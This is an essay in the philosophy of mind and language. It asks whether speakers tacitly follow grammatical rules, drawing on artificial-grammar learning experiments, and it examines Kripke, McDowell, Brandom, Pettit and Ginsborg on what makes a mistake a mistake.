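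One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. The viewers couldn't say why. Something in them must have registered the difference between the two patterns, but they had no belief about it.

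Stich thinks that stored rules of grammar, if we have them, are cut off from most of a speaker's reasoning, and that she can't report them and isn't aware of them. Imagine a linguist who believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If he comes to believe that English has the rule, he will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the part of his mind that handles language, he won't draw that conclusion, even though he uses the rule whenever he speaks.

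Evans makes a similar point with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat shows what it has learnt only by not eating the food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may refuse it, feed it to an enemy, or eat a little every day to build up immunity. Evans agrees that tacit knowledge of a language isn't belief, because speakers use it only to speak and understand the language. Wright, who rejects Evans's account of tacit knowledge, suspects that this argument is decisive against those who think speakers literally believe the axioms.

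But a state doesn't need to be a belief to be a cause. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we use the stimulation of our eyes to infer how far away objects are, and that these stimulations must be beliefs because only beliefs take part in inference. Stich accepts that the process may be very like inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. So he can allow that a subdoxastic state stores a rule and affects what a speaker says, although he suspects that speakers don't store the rules of their grammar in any straightforward way.

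Stich's distinction matters more if we ask whether the speaker herself follows the rule. In Boghossian's story of the malicious scientist, perhaps only Boghossian's brain was following the email rule, and one could likewise say that only a speaker's brain follows her grammar. But the scientist's program produced replies whatever Boghossian thought about answering, while a speaker's grammar helps her say what she has decided to say. Her sentences are her own actions, even if she can't reason with the rules that shaped them. Chomsky introduced the word "cognize" for a speaker's relation to her grammar to try to keep this dispute from depending on the word "know".

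### Searle's demand for access to consciousness

By 1990, Searle required more than causation. He argued that a mental state with content can be unconscious only if it could in principle become conscious. Memories and repressed wishes meet this condition, but the deep rules that linguists attribute to speakers do not, since the linguists say that no speaker could become aware of them.

Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of things in one way rather than another. A person can want water without wanting H₂O if she doesn't know that they are the same. When the desire is conscious, the way she thinks of what she wants makes it a desire for water rather than for H₂O. When it is unconscious, Searle says, nothing is happening except the activity of neurons, and we cannot tell from any description of neurons or behaviour whether she wants water or H₂O. We can call it a desire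 for water only because it is the kind of state that could become conscious as one.

Searle thinks that if a state can't become conscious, we should describe the mechanism and leave out the rule. For example, when we turn our heads to the left, a circuit of neurons turns our eyes to the right by just enough to keep the scene steady. The movement fits a rule about matching the speed of the head, but we add nothing to the explanation by supposing that the circuit follows that rule.

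This is a good account of the eyes, but grammar is different if Evans's evidence turns up. That evidence, about which abilities a speaker acquires and loses together, could support one of two equivalent grammars over the other, and it doesn't depend on what she could become conscious of. It may not support distinctions as fine as the one between wanting water and wanting H₂O, but a linguist may not need such fine distinctions to say that a speaker divides "very very old" in one place and not another.

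Searle also leaves unclear what he means by "in principle". Stich remarks that we might call a hidden state a belief if we found a mechanism actively blocking the person's access to it. Suppose surgeons could connect a speaker's grammar to the parts of her brain involved in consciousness, so that its rules came to mind as she talked. If that would show that she had been following the rules all along, almost any brain state might count as accessible in principle. If it wouldn't, Searle has to explain why adding a connection differs from removing an obstacle.

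### Devitt on what a grammar describes

The philosopher Michael Devitt doubts that grammars are about speakers' minds. In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), he argues that a grammar describes the sentences people produce and hear, and that what goes on in the people who produce them is a separate question. He distinguishes the rules that describe the structure of what an agent produces from any rules by which the agent produces it.

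Devitt illustrates this with the honeybee's dance, an example Sellars had used for another purpose. The angle of the bee's waggling run to the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the length of the run indicates the distance. Biologists could work out much of the code by watching bees and measuring fields, without knowing how a bee's nervous system produces the dance. The nervous system must produce dances that respect the code, but it needn't contain a statement of the code. Devitt thinks a speaker, likewise, must produce sentences that respect her grammar but needn't have a statement of it in her head.

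Followers of Chomsky reply that their grammars are by definition theories of an inner state of the speaker. Devitt can answer that if the evidence for a grammar consists largely of judgements about which sentences are acceptable, calling the grammar a theory of the mind doesn't turn those judgements into evidence about the mind.

Their better reply is that many of the features a grammar describes aren't in the sounds. There is often no silence between one spoken word and the next, and some grammars include elements that nobody pronounces. So these features would seem to be in the mind. Devitt answers that a sentence can have them because of its relations to speakers, just as a coin is money because of how people treat it and not because of its metal. This is reasonable, but it means that facts about speakers help determine the structure of their sentences. If two equivalent grammars divide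 "very very old" differently and one is right, something about speakers must make it right, and we still have to ask what that is.

Devitt's argument therefore does more to show that a successful grammar doesn't prove that speakers have inner rules than to show that they have none. Hahn and Chater reached much the same conclusion from psychology, without denying that Chomsky's grammars are about the mind. To show that speakers have the rules of a grammar inside them, a linguist needs evidence from the speakers as well as from their sentences, such as which verbs children get wrong and what patients with brain damage can no longer say.

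## Recognising a rule one could not state

A native speaker of English says "a lovely little old French clock" and thinks "a French old little lovely clock" sounds wrong. She probably can't say why. But if someone tells her that adjectives of opinion come first, then size, age and origin, she may well reply that of course that is how she does it.

The example involves three abilities, and a person can have one without the others:

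- *producing* the rule, which means stating it when asked;
- *accepting* the rule as one's own when someone else states it;
- *sorting* cases into right and wrong, often with a feeling of rightness, without any statement of the rule.

To pass the test of recognition, one must state the rule or accept a statement of it. Sorting cases isn't enough, because something can sort them correctly without recognising a rule. A vending machine sorts good coins from bad ones, and a driver who stops at red lights because she likes the colour could sort traffic lights as accurately as a police officer.

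Accepting a rule also has to mean more than agreeing that it describes one's behaviour. A woman may accept on her husband's word that she snores when she lies on her back, but she isn't following a rule when she does. To pass the test, a person has to acknowledge the rule as the one she was going by. This requirement is why the test might separate tacit following from mere conforming. If a rule has guided someone's judgements for years, we might expect her to find it familiar when she hears it. That expectation assumes that she sorts well because of the rule, and that people can tell which rules they have gone by. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt both assumptions.

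### Reber's letter strings

In the 1960s, the grammars Chomsky proposed looked too complicated for a small child to learn. *Implicit Learning: 50 Years On* recounts that some researchers concluded that children are born with a universal grammar, while others tried to study the learning in the laboratory with small artificial grammars. The American psychologist Arthur Reber published the best-known of these experiments, beginning in 1967.

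An artificial grammar of this sort is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. To make a grammatical string, one starts at the entrance, follows the arrows to an exit, and writes down the letters on the way. Some arrows loop back to the point they came from, so a letter can repeat. Reber and several later experimenters used a grammar with the letters M, R, T, V and X. It allows MTTVRX, VXVT and VXM but not MVRTR.

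The experiment has three steps:

1. People study a set of grammatical strings, often about twenty. The instructions usually don't mention a grammar, and *Implicit learning*, a handbook chapter, adds that they discourage people from analysing the strings.
2. The experimenter then reveals that rules governed the order of the letters, but doesn't say what the rules were.
3. People see new strings, usually half of them grammatical, and judge each one.

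Reber's subjects in 1967 got 79 per cent correct, and about 65 per cent is typical of later work. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The subjects could not state the rules. In some studies, subjects wrote instructions for newcomers, who then did better than chance but worse than the people who had written them. Reber concluded that his subjects had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

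A typical score is only 15 points above guessing, so the choice of baseline matters. Some experimenters used a control group that had studied no strings. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports two experiments in which untrained people were biased towards features of the strings that aren't specific to the grammar. Trained people didn't have these biases, so subtracting the untrained group's score doesn't show what training added.

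The standard experiment shows that people can sort strings without being able to state the rules. It doesn't test whether they would accept the rules as the ones they had been going by, because nobody shows them the diagram and asks.

### Fragments and examples

A person could score 65 per cent without knowing the grammar. In 1978 Lee Brooks suggested that people compare each new string with strings they remember, and accept it if it is similar enough. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, explain how this differs from using a rule. Someone applying the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks only those two features, and the animal either has both or doesn't. Someone judging by similarity compares the whole animal with particular dogs they remember, and the match can be better or worse.

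In most experiments, grammatical strings also look more like the studied ones, so Brooks and John Vokey varied grammaticality and resemblance separately. Some of their ungrammatical strings closely resembled a studied string, and some of their grammatical ones didn't. Resemblance affected people's judgements but didn't fully explain them. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) argues that comparison with whole strings can account for overall performance only in conditions that help people remember individual strings, such as many repetitions of a few items.

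Dulany, Carlson and Dewey proposed in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment* (1984) that people instead pick up many small, imperfect rules and are conscious of them. They asked students to underline the part of each string that made it grammatical, or cross out the part that made it ungrammatical. Rules based on each student's marks predicted the judgements with no significant remainder. But the marks are ambiguous. A student who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it can't come fourth, or that R and T can't stand together. She may also have rejected the string by feel and then chosen a letter to cross out.

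Perruchet and Pacteau tested a more definite proposal, that people mostly learn which pairs of letters occur. In their first experiment, 59 students spent ten minutes studying twenty strings. Another 30 spent the same time on a list of 51 separate pairs from those strings, with each pair about as frequent as in the strings. For example, XV made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings, so it appeared 4 times on the list. Nobody could work out a grammar for whole strings from this list. Nor could anyone learn from it which letters may begin or end a string, so the hypothesis did not cover test strings that broke the grammar only there. The two groups' judgements of new strings did not differ.

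The second experiment used two kinds of ungrammatical string. One kind contained a pair of letters that the grammar never allows, and the other contained only allowed pairs, but in the wrong places. Someone who knew the grammar would reject both. Students did extremely badly on the second kind, though still better than chance, so they seem to have learnt a little more than pairs. In *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991), a reply to critics, Perruchet and Pacteau include groups of three letters in their account.

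In the third experiment, some students judged strings while others said which letter pairs they recognised. Perruchet and Pacteau used the second group's answers to simulate judgements of whole strings, and found that recognising pairs was enough to account for the first group's performance. If they are right, the students were aware of what they had learnt, but Reber had asked about something else.

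Reber had other evidence from a 1977 study with Selma Lewis, in which people studied some of a grammar's strings and then rearranged scrambled letters into new ones. How often each letter pair appeared in their answers matched the grammar's full set of strings more closely than the strings they had studied, as if they had learned the whole grammar from a sample. But in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) obtained the same result from people who had seen only letter pairs.

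Reber's best evidence is that people who study strings in one set of letters do better than chance on strings that follow the same grammar in another set, where remembering letter pairs such as XV would seem to be no use. This isn't decisive, because a simple model that stores only pairs and groups of three letters can do much better than people on such tests. It can work out during the test which new letters correspond to the old ones. For example, if TT was common in the old strings, a doubled letter in the new ones may well correspond to it.

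The students may still have followed rules, such as "reject any string that contains RT". This is a rule by Hahn and Chater's standard, since it ignores the rest of the string and a string either meets the condition or doesn't. Many rules like this could together agree with the grammar often enough to give a score of 65 per cent. If the students were using such rules, a student who looked at Reber's diagram and said it described what they had been doing would have been wrong.

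The results don't apply directly to native speakers. In "the clocks on the wall are slow", the verb agrees with "clocks", four words earlier. Someone who had learnt only which words often appear side by side might prefer "the wall is". A speaker who gets the agreement right knows more than that, but we can't work out what else she knows from her feeling that the sentence is right.

### When knowledge counts as unconscious

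In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two conditions for concluding that someone learnt something unconsciously. The *information criterion* requires the experimenter to ask about the information that produced the performance. The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. If Reber's subjects relied on pairs of letters, asking them to state the grammar fails the information criterion. Asking for a free description also often fails the sensitivity criterion, because people leave out whatever they are unsure of. Shanks and St. John found no convincing case of unconscious learning in the research they reviewed.

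Zoltán Dienes prefers to test for unconscious knowledge by asking people how confident they are. In 1995 he and his colleagues used two criteria. A person meets the *guessing criterion* for unconscious knowledge if she does better than chance on the answers she calls guesses. She meets the *zero-correlation criterion* if she is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Both criteria depend on how she uses words such as "guess", and a cautious person may call an answer a guess even when she had some slight reason for it.

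In 2005 Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguished *judgement knowledge* from *structural knowledge*. Judgement knowledge is knowledge that a particular string is grammatical. Structural knowledge is whatever knowledge of the strings allows that judgement, such as that R and T don't appear side by side. After each judgement, their subjects said whether it came from a guess, intuition, a rule or a memory. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right. Subjects did better than chance both when they reported intuition and when they reported guessing. Similarly, a speaker who winces at "a French old little lovely clock" can be quite sure that the phrase is wrong without knowing what makes it wrong.

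More recent reviews have made it harder to infer from a failed test of awareness that knowledge is unconscious. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks combined such tests from many experiments on a different task, in which people find a target faster when the layout of the display repeats. Most of the tests had individually found no significant awareness of the repeated layouts, but together they showed that people recognised the layouts slightly more often than chance, an effect small experiments had missed. In 2021 Shanks, Simone Malejka and Vadillo criticised the practice of selecting people who score at chance on a test of awareness and then showing that they perform well on the task. If the test is unreliable, some of the people selected were aware but scored at chance through bad luck.

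These arguments mean that someone may fail the recognition test because the question was about the wrong rule or because the test was too crude, though they don't show that Dienes's subjects were aware of the structure.

### Reasons that people invent

People can also pass the test when they shouldn't. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review, with several experiments of their own, arguing that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

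In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learnt "ocean–moon" were later about twice as likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases give whatever reason seems plausible. Observers who only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants. On this view, a person who names the true cause may simply have a good theory about people like herself.

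Critics argued that the stocking experiment was unfair to the shoppers. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, and each shopper chose once. Ben Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have worked from left to right and, finding no difference, preferred the pair they had examined last. Position would then have affected their choice only through comparisons they might have been able to report. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts quite accurately if they speak while doing a task, but less reliably when asked later why they did it.

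These are good reasons not to conclude that people have no access to their own thinking. They give less support to the test of recognition, which usually takes place afterwards and often asks about something the person never put into words. A later experiment also shows how easily people will accept a principle. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on moral questions. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the person's ratings unchanged. For example, "forbidden" might become "permitted" in the statement that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

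If a speaker accepts the true rule for ordering adjectives but also accepts "short adjectives come before long ones", her acceptance is weak evidence that she was using the true one. An experimenter can guard against this by offering several rules, including plausible ones she can't have been using, and asking her to pick the right one. Even if she picks correctly, she may have worked out which rule fits by trying a few phrases in her head. A linguist who isn't a native speaker could do the same with a list of English phrases, so success by this method would show that she observes her own speech well, but not that she recognised her rule.

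### Quine's circle

Offering several rules doesn't help when the rules are extensionally equivalent, as two grammars can be. Suppose a linguist asks a speaker whether the real parts of "very very old" are "very" and "very old" or "very very" and "old". Quine calls this suggestion, "ask the natives", unimaginative, and he calls the procedure "an oddly warped circle". The linguist was looking for a test of what makes one division the real one. Until he has that test, he doesn't understand the question himself, and he can't make it clearer by asking someone else.

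The speaker may answer without hesitation, and thousands of others may agree with her. Quine thinks such agreement deserves attention, but that it is hard to know what the speakers agree about. He compares it with Smith Stevens's experiments, in which people said when one sound was twice as loud as another. Their answers followed a regular curve when Stevens plotted them against the physical volume. They might all have been making the same error about physical volume. They might have had the same experiences and meant the same by "twice as loud". Or their experiences might have differed, but differences in what they meant by the phrase offset this.

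Quine also describes an experiment that avoids the circle. Leo Apostel and others in Geneva tested whether people notice a similarity among *analytic* sentences, which are true by virtue of their meaning, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be. They gave people several untitled lists, one of them made up of analytic sentences, and asked which list some further sentences belonged in. The subjects only had to sort, so they didn't need to know the word "analytic". Quine reports that the outcome was at best indecisive, but the method is sound, and a linguist could try it with phrases divided in two different ways.

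Quine's argument shows that a speaker's answer can't be what makes one of two equivalent grammars hers, but it leaves open that her answer could be evidence of which one is. If Evans's evidence about learning and loss showed that speakers build "very very old" in one way, the linguist's question would have a clear meaning, and he could check whether speakers answer it correctly. He would then know how far to trust them about other phrases. The argument also doesn't affect questions about conscious steps. A man who doubles 4 by saying "four and four" to himself can tell us so, and we know what he means.

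### Whether a rule must be one its follower can state

In *Rules and similarity*, Hampton (2005) proposes that cognitive scientists call something a rule only if the person following it can state it. Examples are "i before e except after c" and a drinker's rule of taking no spirits after dinner. Without this restriction, he argues, any orderly process would involve rules, even people's tendency to recall the last items on a list first.

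Hampton is right not to infer an inner rule from a regularity, but whether someone can state a rule is a poor guide to whether it helps produce her behaviour. He himself calls it an interesting question whether a stated rule causes behaviour or only justifies it afterwards. A shopper who says that she always chooses the finest knit has stated a rule, but that rule can't have led her to choose one of four identical pairs. So even for stated rules we need separate evidence of what caused the behaviour, and if we can get such evidence, we can also look for it when the person states no rule. The restriction to stated rules is also hard to apply to Dulany's students. A student who crosses out the right letter every time but can't put her reason into words has shown something about her rule, and it seems arbitrary to say that she will have a rule only when she finds the words.

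The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi took nearly the opposite view. His best-known claim is that we can know more than we can tell. *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules* (Allen, 2019) collects many of his examples. Swimmers stay afloat by keeping some air in their lungs when they breathe out and taking in more than usual when they breathe in, but they don't know that they do this. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings her upright. Polanyi worked this rule out himself and said that nobody could ride a bicycle by applying it.

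Polanyi explained such cases by a difference in how we attend to things. A blind man with a stick relies on the pressure on his palm to attend to whatever the tip is touching, without attending to the pressure itself. In the same way, a driver relies on her awareness of the pedals to attend to the road. If she concentrates on her feet instead, her driving gets worse. A skilled person may therefore find it hard to state what she relies on, since she would have to stop relying on it to attend to it.

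Allen uses Polanyi against Searle, who holds that a shopper simply knows how to pay for things and doesn't unconsciously follow the rules of money. Allen replies that the shopper does follow tacit rules, because she acquired this ability by noticing regularities and can exercise it well or badly. He would say the same of an earthworm that learns, after sixty to eighty attempts, to avoid the arm of a tube where it gets a shock. But learning to avoid a place is not yet following a rule, and Allen needs a further reason to think that it is.

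The cyclist is also a weaker example than she seems. An ordinary bicycle pushed off at the right speed without a rider steers in the direction it is falling too, and stays up for some distance. It conforms to Polanyi's rule without any knowledge of it. A rider does much more than the bicycle does alone, but the fact that her path fits the formula isn't evidence that she tacitly knows it.

Faces raise a different problem for the test of recognition. We can pick out a friend in a crowd but usually can't say which features we go by, and Polanyi notes that we often fail to recognise those features when we see them one at a time. So a person may be unable to state the rule or accept it when someone else states it, and the test would then miss any rule she is following.

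Polanyi's examples and Dienes's experiments make it likely that people often know that something is right without being able to say why. They don't show that the unstated reason is always a rule. One of Polanyi's examples, a psychiatrist, comes closer to recognising an unstated rule than the swimmer or the cyclist. He could distinguish genuine epileptic seizures from hysterical ones but couldn't tell his students which signs he used, so he told them to watch him until they could do it too. Perhaps he wouldn't have recognised the rule if someone had stated it, but he could still tell a student that she had got a case wrong.

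## Mistakes, correction and the role of other people

If Polanyi's psychiatrist is right to tell a student that she got a case wrong, there must be a standard that her diagnosis failed to meet, and that standard can't simply be whatever she thought at the time.

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learnt to write out number series when asked. Told to add 2, he does well as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. Ginsborg (2020) recounts in *Wittgenstein on Going On* that the pupil doesn't understand his teacher's objection. His continuation seems right to him, but if that made it right, no one could ever go wrong. Wittgenstein says in section 202 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that thinking one is following a rule isn't the same as following it. He adds in section 258 that if whatever seems right is right, we can't talk about "right" at all.

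An agent is therefore answerable to correction only if some possible act would be wrong by her rule even if it seemed right to her.

### Whether what someone will do settles what she should do

Kripke thought that this requirement refutes dispositionalism even if its defenders can deal with finitude and error. A tired woman who means addition by "+" may answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57, without having changed what she means. According to Kripke, her meaning addition implies that she *should* say 125 if she intends to keep to that meaning. He says the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive", so facts about what she will do can't settle what she ought to do.

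Philosophers disagree about what "normative" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading on which meaning something by a word obliges the speaker to use it in certain ways. On another reading, the speaker's state of mind has to guide her and give her something to cite in defence of her answer.

Yamada argues that following a rule has success conditions but need not justify anything, including conforming to the rule. Someone who follows "if C, do A" succeeds only if she does A when C is the case. Yamada imagines Hans, an SS officer who follows the rule to kill any Jews in sight. Nothing justifies Hans in doing so. If he lets someone go, he has broken his rule, but that needn't be bad in any sense. Yamada also describes a man who always checks his alarm clock before bed but forgets one evening. His lapse is noteworthy because he has the habit, but nobody would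 criticise it as wrong.

He adds that dispositions don't have to explain these success conditions. What a person does and would do helps make it true that she is following "if C, do A". But it is a platitude that the rule requires A when C holds, and this doesn't depend on her. Similarly, facts about someone's mind make it true that she believes the number of stars is odd, but they don't make the number odd.

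Yamada is right that a rule needn't justify anything, but his reply doesn't fully explain what is wrong with 115. If the woman's rule is addition, 115 trivially breaks it, but Kripke's sceptic asked what makes addition her rule. Also, by Yamada's own description, the man with the alarm clock hasn't made a mistake, whereas the woman who says 115 has. Success conditions alone don't explain this difference.

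Ginsborg (2011) defends a more modest version of Kripke's objection in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*. She agrees that meaning addition yesterday doesn't oblige anyone to say 125 today, since a speaker may start using the sign differently. But if someone has adopted a rule, we can call her answers correct or mistaken, which a disposition alone doesn't allow. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but nobody says it has made a mistake when it fails to dissolve in saturated water. So a theory of rule-following has to explain why the woman's 115 is a mistake when the salt's failure to dissolve isn't.

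### Kripke's community and McDowell's criticism

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein describes when people may say that someone means addition, and why saying so is useful. It doesn't rely on a fact about the woman that makes addition her rule. People may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and his wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. Answering 5 for 68 + 57 would be too bizarre to look like such a slip. Saying that someone means addition is useful because people rely on each other's answers, as when a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

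This describes a child at school fairly well. Her teacher corrects her until she gives the expected answers often enough, and then says that she has learnt to count. A trained animal is a harder case. A parrot that says "green" when it sees green things may agree with English speakers as reliably as a small child does. Kripke could reply that people will come to rely on the child in all kinds of dealings, but not on the parrot. In that case, agreement in answers isn't enough, and he has to say what else matters.

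The solution also seems to presuppose rules. Suppose people should say "Jones means addition" when his answers agree with theirs. A sceptic can suggest that their rule was to say it when his answers agree until next Tuesday, and when they disagree after that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for anyone who denies that there are facts about meaning but still wants sentences about meaning to have a definite use. Blackburn objected in 1984 that a community is no better placed than an individual. A community has only ever done a finite number of sums, and these fit some version of quus as well as they fit plus.

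In a paper published the same year, McDowell argued that agreement can't replace correctness. If people at bottom only utter sounds and feel confident about them, then calling someone mistaken means only that her answer differs from everyone else's. One person who reacts blindly has no standard of correctness, and adding others who react the same way doesn't create one.

McDowell thinks Kripke needed a communal solution only because he accepted Wittgenstein's paradox. McDowell would instead "correct the misunderstanding on which it depends", which is that whatever a person has in mind needs an interpretation before it can sort acts into right and wrong. Someone brought up to use signposts sees which way to go without having to interpret them. McDowell treats this as bedrock, and thinks that if we try to describe people at a deeper level, without words like "correct", we won't find meaning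 there.

His criticism of the communal solution is persuasive, but his own view doesn't explain how a child gets from merely reacting to signposts to understanding them. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* raises this problem for everyone who denies that we can explain meaning in more basic terms. They need to describe how a child without concepts acquires some, but a full description may reduce those concepts to what she had before.

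### Brandom on treating acts as correct

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also makes correctness a social matter in *Making It Explicit* (1994), but he doesn't equate it with agreement. He argues that norms can't always be stated rules, because people would need a further rule to apply each one correctly, which leads to the regress that Sellars and Wittgenstein described. He also argues that norms can't be regularities in behaviour, because nobody could then break one. Whatever a person does next will fit some regularity in what she has done so far. We need to say which regularity she ought to keep, and we can't learn that from the regularities themselves.

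Brandom argues instead that norms are implicit in how people treat acts as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf of the right kind. Nobody has stated this rule, but the others beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. By beating him, they treat his entry as wrong, even if they have no word for "wrong".

The pattern of beatings also fits many rules, so Brandom doesn't identify the norm with it. If the others beat someone who had the right leaf, the mistake is theirs. A penalty can also be a change in what someone is entitled to do, as when the intruder loses the right to attend a festival. Brandom accepts that we can't explain such practices without normative words such as "entitled" somewhere.

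In a language, people hold one another to much more complicated norms. Someone who says that a lamp is green also commits herself to the claim that it is coloured, and others can object if she then says it is red all over. A parrot that says "green" can tell green things from others, but it makes no such commitments, because it doesn't treat "green" as a reason to say "coloured". A child who has just learnt to recite numbers may be in much the same position. She begins to follow the rules of counting as she and the adults around her treat what she says as claims she must answer for. If she counts six spoons, for example, she can't also say that there are five.

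*Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the first chapter of Brandom's book one of its most unsatisfactory, and says he wants to take the concept of a social norm as primitive in explaining meaning. If we grant him social norms, he can explain why 115 is a mistake. But a community's norms may still fit more than one account of what its words mean, so Kripke's sceptic can ask which rule the community is enforcing.

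### Pettit on how a standard could arise

Pettit tries to explain how creatures could come to follow rules in the first place. He imagines "humanoids", who are like us except that they don't yet follow any, and asks what would lead them to do so. He is mainly interested in properties that they can't define, such as being red or being a tool. He describes three steps:

1. *Sensitisation.* The humanoids learn to respond to a pattern, as a pigeon learns to peck at triangular doors. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he would say the same of a simple robot that did this. But the pigeon has no thoughts about triangularity itself, so it can't try to get triangles right.
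2. *Joint action.* To hunt together, the humanoids need to know what kind of animal the others are after. They begin to think about kinds as well as particular animals, and to use names for them, such as "tigroo".
3. *Teaching and learning.* Some humanoids teach others to recognise tigroos. Teacher and learner assume that they are looking for the same kind of animal.

After the second step, the humanoids still can't make mistakes. If one says "tigroo" and her companion disagrees, they may just walk away. At most, each follows what Pettit calls a solipsistic rule, to say "tigroo" when her own sensitivity prompts her to. The same prompting also determines whether the word is right, so she can't get it wrong.

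Teaching changes this. If both parties assume they are tracking the same kind of animal and can generally recognise it, a disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. They look for an explanation, such as distance, bad light or poor eyesight. Often the best way to find out who is wrong is to ask others and side with the majority. A colour-blind man who can't see a difference that everyone else sees has good reason to think the problem is with him. He defers to them because their judgements are evidence about the colours, not just to get along. Over time the humanoids learn which conditions mislead them, and can correct themselves without asking anyone.

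A child learning to count can go through the same process. When she and her brother get different totals for the same spoons, they assume there is one right answer and look for the spoon one of them missed.

Pettit explains better than Kripke or Brandom why people should care about correction, because on his account it helps them get something right. He holds that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers when nothing hinders them. A hindrance is whatever best explains a disagreement between people who are tracking the same property. Pettit therefore avoids having to list all the normal conditions in advance, which Warren's dispositionalism seems to require. But his account assumes that people are tracking the same property, and a sceptic will ask what makes it the same.

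### Ginsborg's primitive sense of what fits

Ginsborg begins with a child who learns to count by twos from the example and encouragement of others. Nobody tells her to add two, and she may not understand "plus". She gets to 40 and says 42. If someone asks whether she should have said 43, she may have no explanation, but she can still insist that 42 comes next. Ginsborg accepts that the child really does regard 42 as appropriate, given the numbers she has already said, and that this doesn't depend on her recognising that 42 fits a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness *primitive normativity*.

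A parrot that learns to say "green" has no such sense of what is appropriate. Otherwise, Ginsborg thinks we can explain what the parrot and the child do in the same way, by their training and their natural tendency to generalise from it in one way and not another. The child regards 42 as appropriate because she is naturally disposed to say it, and her sense that it is appropriate doesn't cause her to say it.

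Ginsborg argues that we need this sense to understand how counting could help a child grasp a rule. If she had to grasp "add two" before she could count by twos, she couldn't come to grasp it by counting. If she acquired only a disposition like the parrot's, it is hard to see why that would give her any grasp of the rule.

On Ginsborg's account, someone means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum and to regard each answer as appropriate in light of her previous ones. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she hasn't said what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake.

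This works for occasional slips, but less well for Smith, who always forgets to carry and is disposed to regard her answers as appropriate. Ginsborg assumes for the purposes of her paper that dispositionalists can answer the objection about error.

Another child might say 43 after 40 and be just as confident. Ginsborg holds that 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't, so the two children's claims aren't equally good. She thinks we are entitled to say so even though we have no neutral argument to settle it. She also separates appropriateness from correctness. Someone who meant quus would be correct, by his own meaning, to answer 5 to 68 + 57, but 5 still wouldn't be the appropriate way to go on from his earlier sums. This gives her a standard that doesn't depend on how things seem to each child, but her only support for it is our own sense of what fits.

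In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019), Alexander Miller objects that there is no reason to prefer Ginsborg's account to McDowell's or to Barry Stroud's similar view. But the example of the child who learns to count seems to provide one, since Ginsborg describes a stage between reacting like a parrot and grasping a rule, and McDowell doesn't.

### Someone who has always been alone

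An imaginary woman who has lived alone on an island since infancy is a better test of whether following a rule requires other people than Robinson Crusoe, who learnt English before his shipwreck. Each morning she cuts a notch in a post and drops a shell into a hole. One day she finds one more notch than shells and remembers cutting twice on a morning when she was half asleep. She fills in the extra notch, and seems to have corrected a mistake without anyone's help.

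Kripke allows us to say that someone like her follows rules, but he thinks that in saying so we take her into our community and apply our own criteria to her. On his view, we can't say it of her considered in isolation. His solution therefore requires a community, but it doesn't require that anyone has ever corrected her. McDowell would find it harder to include her, because he explains rule-following by training in a custom, and she has had no training.

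For Brandom, people's attitudes towards one another create the status of being correct or incorrect. If the woman left the extra notch alone, nobody would be there to object. An outside observer might interpret her as following a rule, but her own practice wouldn't establish one. Brandom's account therefore makes correction by others necessary, at least in the sense that others must be able to treat her acts as right or wrong.

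The philosopher Claudine Verheggen also thinks that other people are necessary, but only one other person. On her view, a person becomes aware that she might be mistaken only by talking with someone else about things around them both. The two needn't share a community's rules for using words.

Pettit mentions in a footnote that a solitary humanoid might notice that her responses vary, work out what interferes with them, and try to track the property that shows up when nothing interferes. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely, so correction by others is usual on his account but not strictly necessary. Ginsborg's account does not strictly require it either. The child she describes learns from other people, but the disposition and the sense of appropriateness belong to the child, and her definition allows a solitary person to have both.

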